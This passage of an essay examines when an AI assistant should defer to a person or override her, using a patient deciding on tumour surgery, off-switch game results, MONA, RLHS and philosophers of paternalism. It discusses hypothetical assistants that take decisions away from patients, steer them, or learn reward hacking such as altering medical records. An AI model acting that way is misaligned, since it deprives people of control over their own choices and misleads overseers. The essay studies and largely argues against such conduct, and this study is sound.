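Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reconstructed the game with a machine that learns a person's utilities from her stated choices. They again found that when the person sometimes errs, the machine defers only if it represents its own uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 imperfect choices to learn from, a machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred. They also showed that a machine certain of her utilities never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, if communicating reduces utility at all. Somebody who wants her assistant to ask her should make it easy to do so.

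The same paper warns against questions that force a person to rank options she can't compare. She may want both to live longer and to stay independent, and be unable to rank two treatments that trade one aim against the other. If the assistant insists on an answer, she may answer differently on different days and look irrational. An assistant that is certain of her utilities would then stop consulting her. Benavoli and colleagues would let her say that she can't compare the options.

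They have no theorem for differing beliefs. They acknowledge that such differences undermine their guarantees, because a person and a machine with the same tastes can still choose differently, and they leave the problem for future work. They attribute it to value learning, which takes only tastes from the person and leaves the machine's beliefs about the world to be learned separately.

They attribute this criticism to Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. That game is narrower than the description suggests, because its human and AI begin with the same prior and see different things. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type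 are equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "shall I run it?", the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to 7/4. So an assistant can be right to bypass a perfectly rational person who shares its goals. But the assistant in this example can't tell her what kind of code it has. If it could, she would run the code only when it was compatible, for an average of 2.

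Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the AI can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. When communication is only partial, giving the human more information or letting the AI say a little more can, counterintuitively, make it best for the AI to defer less often. People who want to stay in control therefore can't assume that every extra message from the AI will help.

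Exchanging observations doesn't resolve a difference in priors. In the running example, the predictor's report of 0.6 is six times as likely if the tumour is aggressive as if it isn't, which moves the patient from 0.2 to 0.6. An assistant that accepted the same evidence but started from 0.02 would end up at about 0.11. They have shared all their evidence and still disagree about whether to operate. Policy alignment uses her prior. The trusted-predictor rule does too, unless she would rather use the assistant's, perhaps because it knows better how common aggressive tumours are.

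### Helping someone who will act on a wrong model

An assistant with better probabilities may still be unable to impose its choice, because the person can take back control. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) studies an AI and a human who want the same things but disagree about how the world works. The AI has the correct model and commits to a way of acting, and the human responds in whatever way looks best by her own model.

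In their driving example, a motorway's faster lanes are riskier. The human overestimates the chance of an accident and can override the AI, at some loss to both. Suppose the fast lane is really worth 10, the middle lane 7 and the slow lane 4, and an override subtracts 1. An AI that assumes she shares its model picks the fast lane. She takes over and moves to the slow lane, for a total of 3. An AI that adopts her model picks the slow lane and gets 4. An AI that understands her model picks the middle lane, which she will tolerate, and gets 7.

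The paper's simulations gave the same ordering, both on this motorway and in a grid world where the pair collect food and maintain a shelter. Each simulation ran for 100 steps. An AI that planned around the human's mistaken model did considerably better than one that ignored her mistake or one that adopted it. Ignoring the mistake was worst when overrides carried a small penalty. With a larger penalty, the human intervened less and the AI could get closer to the best possible result.

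So if the patient will refuse the operation whatever her assistant says, it might propose another scan in a month, which could be much better than waiting indefinitely, according to the predictor's probability. But an assistant that chooses its proposals by how she will react is steering her, and the model doesn't account for her objection to that. The model also assumes that the AI is right. An assistant with a bad predictor could use the same method to lead her gradually into a mistake, so the assistant should tell her what it would recommend if she trusted the predictor's probability, and why it is proposing something else.

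### Judging consequences or judging steps

*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, trains an AI system on ratings that human evaluators give after seeing a simulation of what happens when someone takes its advice. In ordinary training from human feedback, evaluators rate advice when they receive it, so their ratings include their own forecasts of how things will turn out. In simulations on three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, hindsight feedback significantly improved how well users fared compared with immediate feedback, while keeping their satisfaction high. There was also some evidence that the benefit carried over to tasks outside the training.

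The method resembles the trusted-predictor rule, because the human provides the values and the simulator provides the probabilities. If asked for an immediate rating, the patient would rate advice to wait at 84 and advice to operate at 78. If the simulator showed her outcomes in which six tumours in ten were aggressive, her average ratings would be 52 for waiting and 74 for operating, and training would favour the operation. Because she rates outcomes one at a time, her mistaken 0.2 probability of an aggressive tumour doesn't affect the ratings.

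But the method no longer protects her against a bad predictor, because it doesn't require a simulator she would trust. If the real share of aggressive tumours were 0.2, the same training would teach the system to recommend needless surgery. *RLHS* notes that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. For example, a simulation of the next few months would miss side effects that appear after ten years.

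*MONA* (2025), or myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, takes the opposite approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for all the good results that follow from it. This can teach a system multi-step reward hacking, in which it scores highly by following a plan its designers didn't intend. A hospital assistant might learn to alter patients' records because doing so makes its results look better at the end of the year. In *MONA*, the system gets credit for a step only from the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. If the overseer sees no benefit in altering the records, the system has no reason to learn to do it. It could still learn to make a single bad step look good, but *MONA* treats that as an easier problem.

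This is close to policy alignment, since the system learns to do what somebody else expects to work, but it can't learn from results that the overseer didn't foresee. If the overseer shares the patient's probability of 0.2 and her utilities, and neither option brings immediate reward, advice to wait scores 84 and advice to operate scores 78. The system will then recommend waiting even if operations keep turning out better. An overseer who trusted the predictor could consult it before giving approval. After a report of 0.6, advice to wait would score 52 and advice to operate 74, so the system would learn to follow the trusted-predictor rule.

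## Leaving the decision with the person

Suppose the patient hears the predictor's 0.6, doesn't believe it, and decides to wait. Judged by the predictor's probability and her own utilities, waiting is 22 points worse than the operation. An assistant that arranged the operation anyway would be acting on her values and replacing only a probability that it considers mistaken. The trusted-predictor rule allows this only if she would prefer it, and people can want to decide for themselves even when they think somebody else is the better judge. Demski accounted for such people when he said that an assistant should tell users the plans it finds only if they like to be told.

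Philosophers have long argued about whether this kind of correction wrongs the person. They call it paternalism when someone interferes with others against their will for their own good.

### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought a passer-by could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to fall into the river. The passer-by acts on the man's values and on better information about the bridge, much as the assistant would for the patient.

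But Mill held that when there is a danger but no certainty of harm, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk. Other people should warn him and then let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

By this standard, the assistant should warn the patient and leave the decision to her. There is time to tell her, and even at a probability of 0.6, waiting has a 40% chance of turning out better for her.

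However, Mill's reason for the limit applies better to a passer-by than to an assistant that knows the patient's utilities. Suppose the man would lose 100 points by falling. If reaching the other side is worth 1 point to him, he would be wrong to cross when the chance of collapse is above about 1%. If his daughter is ill on the other side and reaching her is worth 100 points, he would be right to cross at any chance up to 50%. A passer-by can't tell which case applies, but an assistant that knew his utilities could, and it could do the same calculation for the patient.

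If ignorance of other people's motives were the only reason for Mill's limit, the limit would weaken as assistants got better at learning what people value. One reply is that assistants still learn this unreliably, so an assistant may be as wrong about a person's motives as the passer-by. Mill also had a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. He held that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if another way would be better in itself.

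### When the mistake is about facts

Joel Feinberg developed the idea behind the bridge case into a position called soft paternalism. Jessica Begon's review *Recent Work on: Paternalism* explains that, on this view, we may protect adults from the harmful results of choices that aren't voluntary but must not interfere with their voluntary choices, however badly those turn out. A choice can fail to be voluntary because somebody forced it, or because the chooser lacked relevant facts, was emotionally disturbed, reasoned badly or didn't think carefully.

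Until the patient hears the report, she lacks a relevant fact. If she were about to give up the last surgery appointment, a soft paternalist could approve of an assistant holding it for a day while trying to reach her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* applies the same reasoning to a man about to cross a dangerous bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can explain the danger to him, a soft paternalist would hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about it. If he knows and wants to die, they would have to let him cross.

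The position is less clear once she has heard the report and rejected it. If disbelief counts as a lack of knowledge, soft paternalism would let experts overrule anyone who disagrees with them. It seems better to ask what she could know. Nobody yet knows whether the tumour is aggressive, so she doesn't lack a fact that the assistant has. She can know that the predictor reported 0.6 and how often tumours with that rating have proved aggressive. If she understands both and still decides to wait, her choice is about as well informed as it can be.

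A weak paternalist corrects only mistakes about facts, while a strong paternalist also corrects mistaken values. The encyclopedia's example is someone about to jump out of a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, only a strong paternalist may restrain him. An assistant that changed the patient's probability but kept her utilities would be a weak paternalist, at least in intention. But her behaviour also fits the stoical reading, on which she has no false belief to correct. If that reading were right and the assistant chose the hopeful one, it would overrule her values in trying to correct a factual mistake.

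Begon also collects objections to soft paternalism itself. Choices are voluntary to different degrees, and it is hard to justify letting so much depend on whether a choice falls just above or just below a threshold. Richard Arneson points out that a person's settled values may include a taste for impetuous decisions and a dislike of careful thought. Whoever sets the threshold may also follow existing prejudices about certain groups. An assistant could easily do this without anyone intending it. If its data showed that elderly patients reject good advice more often, it might require more proof of competence from them, including those who had understood everything.

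### Whether distrust is an insult

Other philosophers think the wrong lies in the paternalist's attitude. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll, 2018) sets out Seana Shiffrin's account, in which a paternalist substitutes her own judgement or agency for another person's, in a matter legitimately under that person's control, on the grounds that hers is at least as likely to be superior. This can happen even when the two agree about what is good. For example, hiding a smoker's cigarettes without permission is paternalistic on this view even if the smoker wants to stop.

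Begon describes a doctor who fears that a patient will refuse surgery and so operates before the patient regains consciousness. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have agreed. A surgeon who discovers a tumour during another operation and can't wake the patient to ask also operates without consent, but not to avoid hearing the answer.

Software doesn't have motives in the ordinary sense, but a hospital could look for the same pattern in its records. If the assistant usually consults patients who are likely to agree and acts without asking when it predicts a refusal, it is bypassing people because it treats their judgment as unreliable. A lack of time would produce that pattern only if the patients likely to refuse were also the urgent cases.

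Jonathan Quong's definition is more favourable to the assistant. He also requires a negative judgement about the person's ability to choose well, but he assesses that ability on the assumption that the person has the relevant information. Helping someone who lacks information through no fault of her own doesn't insult her, so the assistant doesn't insult the patient by noticing that she hasn't seen the report. But if she has seen it and the assistant overrules her, it must think that she has reasoned badly or decided out of fear, which is the kind of judgement Quong objects to.

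Such a judgement may not be insulting at all. Peter de Marneffe points out that governments substitute their judgement for ours whenever they set a speed limit, and that this may imply only that we make the mistakes everyone makes. The patient might happily admit that she is bad at estimating the chance of cancer.

In a 2016 paper that Begon discusses, David Enoch responds to this difficulty by arguing that we may wrong someone by acting on a belief about her poor judgement, even if the evidence supports the belief and we don't wrong her by holding it. He suggests that her autonomy gives us an exclusionary reason, a reason to leave a consideration out of our deliberations entirely instead of weighing it against others. The assistant may therefore believe that she will refuse and that refusing will leave her 22 points worse off, but it must not count this in favour of going ahead without her.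 Taken very broadly, the exclusion would also forbid the assistant to explain the figures more carefully to someone likely to misread them. That would be hard to accept, so the exclusion probably has to cover bypassing her but not every response to her weaknesses.

### Who has the authority to decide

Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Linda Zagzebski adapted to beliefs, helps separate the two things the patient might hand over. Raz holds that you have reason to follow an authority if doing so serves your own reasons better than following your own judgement would, and the matter is not one you should decide for yourself.

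The theorem about total trust concerns only the first of these conditions. It can show that the patient expects to do better with the predictor's figures (88.4 against 84), but not that she should leave the decision to someone else. Most people would say it matters little whether she works out the probability of cancer herself, but a good deal whether she chooses her own operation. She can then defer to the predictor about tumours without letting the assistant decide what happens to her body.

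In a paper on adaptive preferences, which people form in response to limited options, Enoch distinguishes two values of autonomy, nonalienation and sovereignty. If the words have their ordinary meanings, an assistant that acts on the patient's utilities with better probabilities might serve nonalienation, because her life would go as she wants, but violate sovereignty, because she wouldn't be the one running it.

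Groll defends a right that would explain why this is a loss. He argues that competent adults have the sole right to act purely or overridingly for their own good, so anyone else needs their authorisation. In his example, Fatima is losing her hearing and wants to go to a loud concert. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her, which violates her property rights. In a second version, she needs to borrow Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob has taken nothing of hers, but many people would still call this paternalism, and Groll thinks Rob still wrongs her by acting for her good without caring whether she welcomes it. An assistant that quietly failed to book follow-up appointments for patients who chose to wait would be acting like Rob when he hides his own keys.

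Groll argues that this right doesn't rule out presents and surprise parties, because we normally presume that people have implicitly authorised such kindnesses. The kindness becomes objectionable if we believe they haven't, or if we don't care whether they have. The same presumption could cover an assistant that reorders a patient's usual medicine, but not an operation, because nobody would presume consent to one from silence.

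### The doctor who defers

Andrew Critch, whose conversation with Demski helped produce policy alignment, describes a doctor in a similar position in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), written with David Krueger. Allan is bedridden but alert, and Dr Betty is confident that he should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires her to ask for his consent, and she expects him to say no. However sure she is that he should have the drug, we expect her to accept his answer and not slip it in with his other medicines.

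The case shows how widely people accept such deference, but it doesn't isolate the reason. Critch and Krueger don't say whether Allan has the facts wrong or just dislikes being sedated. The law may also exist because confident doctors are often mistaken. Even if doctors were never mistaken, there would be a reason for the law, because patients who knew that doctors hid drugs in their medicines would have grounds to refuse every pill.

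Critch and Krueger compare two rules for a deferential AI system. It could defer when the human is more likely to be right, or when the human will believe that it should have deferred. The rules lead to different decisions when people are wrong but still want the system to defer, for instance because they want humans to stay in control as a matter of policy. When the patient's probability is 0.2 and a well-tested predictor's is 0.6, the first rule lets the assistant take over, but the second doesn't if she would resent it afterwards.

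The second rule is weak because her later opinion may depend on luck. If the surgeon finds an aggressive tumour, she may be grateful that nobody listened to her, and if not, she may be furious, although the assistant made the same decision on the same evidence. Asking her in advance avoids this, and also avoids giving the assistant a stake in what she later believes.

Deference can also go too far. Critch and Krueger note that many people could suffer or die if an AI system that ran a city's electrical grid deferred to a single person who wanted to shut it down. But Mill's protection covers only conduct that concerns the interests of the person who chooses. The shutdown would affect a whole city, whereas the patient's operation mostly affects her.

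### Putting the wish to decide into the utility function

A supporter of the trusted-predictor rule can reply that none of this requires a separate principle. If the patient wants to decide for herself, her utilities should already include that wish. Demski's formula assigns utilities to complete descriptions of the world, which include who made the decision.

Suppose she values deciding for herself at v points, whatever she chooses. As in the earlier example, she would adopt the predictor's report. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the report will be 0.6 and an 80% chance that it will be 0.1.

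| Arrangement | Expected utility by her own probabilities |
|---|---|
| She decides without hearing the report | 84 + v |
| The assistant decides, using the report | 88.4 |
| The assistant takes over only if the report is 0.6 | 88.4 + 0.8v |
| The assistant tells her the report and she decides | 88.4 + v |

If she must either decide without the report or hand the choice over completely, she should keep the choice whenever v is more than 4.4. The rule then forbids the assistant to take over, because she would not prefer it. If the assistant takes over only when the report is 0.6, she loses control one time in five, so she should accept that arrangement unless v is more than 22. Telling her the report is at least as good as every other arrangement in the table for any v of zero or more, so the exact size of v matters only when the assistant can't reach her or she would not believe the report.

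The assistant would have to learn v from her, and it could make the same mistakes as with her other utilities. If it puts v at 3 when it is really 8, it will take over when she would have been 3.6 points better off deciding without the report. Her behaviour can also be ambiguous. A patient who refuses to delegate may love making her own decisions, or she may think the predictor is poor. If she distrusts it enough, she would refuse even if v were zero. An assistant that mistook her distrust for a love of control would go on deferring after she had come to trust the predictor. Mistaking a love of control for distrust is worse, because the assistant would show her the predictor's excellent record, conclude that her objection had gone, and take over.

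To tell these patients apart, the assistant could first ask each one what each report would mean to her, and then whether she would hand over the choice. If she says she would adopt a report of 0.6 but still refuses to delegate, distrust of the reported probabilities doesn't explain her refusal. But she may still worry that the assistant misunderstands her utilities.

A commenter on *Policy Alignment* thought that describing humans as having a utility function hides part of what they want, such as "yeah, I want to do X, but don't force me to do it". The commenter saw an advantage in Demski's approach because it could respect such wishes even when they are incoherent. Demski agreed that his proposal might handle them better than value learning does, but he had considered only the simpler case of a coherent person.

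A deeper objection is that however many points a wish is worth, higher stakes can outweigh it. A v of 30 protects the patient's choice when 22 points are at stake. But suppose that waiting with an aggressive tumour were worth −100 to her instead of 20. At a probability of 0.6, operating would still be worth 74, but waiting would be worth −20. The difference is 94, so an assistant that added up the points would overrule her. Yet we don't usually think that competent patients lose the right to refuse treatment when their illness becomes more serious.

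In earlier work that Begon describes, Groll says a doctor can treat a patient's will either as one consideration among others, perhaps the weightiest, or as authoritative, so that the others no longer count. Someone who decides for an incompetent patient may reasonably treat her will as one consideration, since forced treatment is distressing and people's lives go better when their wishes shape them. A competent patient would resent this weighing even if it came out in her favour. An assistant that calculates v and then lets a person choose because v is large enough is treating her will as one consideration among others rather than as authoritative.

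Making v infinite would not solve the problem, because the assistant would then do anything to raise even slightly the chance that she makes the decision, such as delaying an urgent operation in case she wakes up. Making her autonomy a goal also gives the assistant a reason to override her. It could force the operation on her so that she lives to make her own decisions for another ten years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a respectable version of this argument, that one may restrict people's autonomy in the short run to advance it in the long run, for instance by keeping mind-destroying drugs from them.

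A limit on what the assistant may do has neither consequence. The assistant doesn't operate on a competent patient who has refused, and it uses her utilities and the predictor's probabilities to choose among the remaining actions. The drawback is that some patients who never gave permission would have been glad of the help. But patients who want the assistant to take over can say so in advance, and a patient who has been overruled can't undo an operation. The limit therefore seems the better default for serious and irreversible decisions that mainly affect the person herself.

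### How people respond to machine advice

Leaving the decision with people protects their judgement only if they use it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three studies of how people revise their moral judgements after advice from large language models:

- In the first, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but AI advice about everyday moral dilemmas persuaded them just as much.
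- In the second, they talked with a real model. Neither its past performance nor how trustworthy they judged it to be affected how far it persuaded them.
- In the third, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than an unexplained recommendation did, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one response at a time, when the advice "seems good enough". If so, an assistant can infer little from people's deference about whether they trust it in the sense that the trusted-predictor rule requires. A patient might follow advice from a system that she rates as untrustworthy. By contrast, in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, beliefs about an AI's accuracy were the main influence on reliance. The tasks may explain the difference. People can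 often check whether an AI has corrected a sentence properly, but a moral dilemma seldom has an answer they can check, so an AI's past performance may seem irrelevant. Medical advice involves both checkable questions and moral ones.

The effect may also outlast a single decision. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use "belief offloading" for cases in which people let an AI system form and maintain their beliefs. This requires that a person adopt a belief at least partly because of the system's output, reason or act on it, and continue to be guided by it in other situations. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to identify with a "posh" group, although their own beliefs might have led them to the cheaper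 Aldi.

The paper is a conceptual analysis, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. Its conditions don't distinguish well-founded from careless reliance. A patient who sensibly adopted 0.6 from a predictor with an excellent record, had the operation and kept believing the figure would meet all three conditions. The supermarket example is more worrying because a suggestion about shopping changes how someone sees herself. After many conversations in which she asks only for a probability, the patient might similarly adopt the system's general attitude to surgery. If an assistant later learned her utilities from her choices, those utilities would partly reflect its own influence.

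Offloading would also weaken policy alignment. If the patient takes all her medical beliefs from the assistant, her probabilities will match its own, so asking what she thinks will no longer be an independent check on its errors. Guingrich and colleagues add that many millions of people use a few chatbots, so one update to a model could shift beliefs in the same direction across a whole population.

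### Consent, disclosure and veto

The simplest protection is to ask for permission in advance, separately for each kind of decision. A patient may be happy to let an assistant time her medicines by its own forecasts but want to make every choice about surgery herself. Broad permission would be hard to justify, since trust in a predictor on one question doesn't carry over to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines paternalism as interference without consent, so the assistant no longer acts paternalistically if she has actually consented, though a guess that she would have consented isn't enough.

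Mill's discussion of poisons suggests how to record such permission. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale because it would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to buy for legitimate purposes. He preferred that the seller write down the buyer's name, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose, sometimes with a witness present, as evidence in case of a dispute. A hospital could similarly record which decisions the patient handed over, what it had told her about the predictor's track record, and which version of the predictor she agreed to. Someone could then check whether a later decision fell within her permission without relying on the assistant's memory.

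When the assistant disagrees with the patient, it should tell her before acting and say what they disagree about. Critch and Krueger describe an intern, Bob, who sees a doctor, Alice, prescribe penicillin to a patient with a severe allergy to it. Bob sensibly infers that she doesn't know about the allergy, and asks whether she has taken it into account. If he assumed that she had her facts right, he would have to conclude that she wanted to harm the patient or that the allergy had gone. The assistant can likewise tell the patient that she seems to put the chance at about 0.2, that the predictor puts it at 0.6, and that by her own ratings surgery becomes the better choice above about 0.29. She can then correct any figure that is wrong, including the assistant's account of her beliefs.

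People are more willing to have an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% death rate, so giving both figures reduces the risk of steering the patient. George Tsai, whose argument Begon summarises, holds that even rational persuasion can be paternalistic if it comes before people have had a chance to think for themselves. An assistant could therefore ask the patient whether she wants its recommendation now or after she has considered the options.

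Some patients don't want to know their chance of having cancer, even if, as Mill thought, a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that a drug is poisonous. Shiffrin considers it paternalistic to give people options they have said they would rather not have. So the assistant should ask every patient at the start what they want to hear, because asking only when the news was bad would give it away.

A right of veto is weaker than a requirement of consent, because the assistant may proceed if the person doesn't reply. If patients miss one message in ten, a hospital that operates unless they object will operate on one in ten of those who would have refused. Surgery therefore needs an explicit yes, while a veto is enough for buying a $2 lottery ticket or moving an appointment. A veto should stop the action without the person having to show that the predictor is wrong. The exceptions are the ones Mill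 allowed, such as delirium, and decisions that put other people at serious risk. The assistant must not treat a person's disagreement as evidence of delirium. A fairer test is whether the person can state the prediction and what might happen under each option.

She must also be able to withdraw her trust later. Mill argued that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because we respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and he would be giving up all future use of his in a single act. Handing over medical decisions is far less extreme, but permission she could never take back would have the same defect to a lesser degree. Mill added that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds the result at least endurable, and that staying is no longer evidence of this once he can't leave. Similarly, if the patient couldn't easily stop using the assistant, her continued use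 wouldn't be a sign that it suits her.

Being able to withdraw causes a problem for people who hand over a decision because they expect to panic. If the patient asks the assistant to ignore her fears on the day of the operation, and then on that day tells it to stop, she has given it two conflicting instructions. She could settle in advance how to cancel the arrangement, for example by telling a named friend as well as the assistant. Whatever she settles, the surgeon should stop if she is frightened but understands what she is refusing, because a delay lets her change her mind again, which she can't do after the operation.
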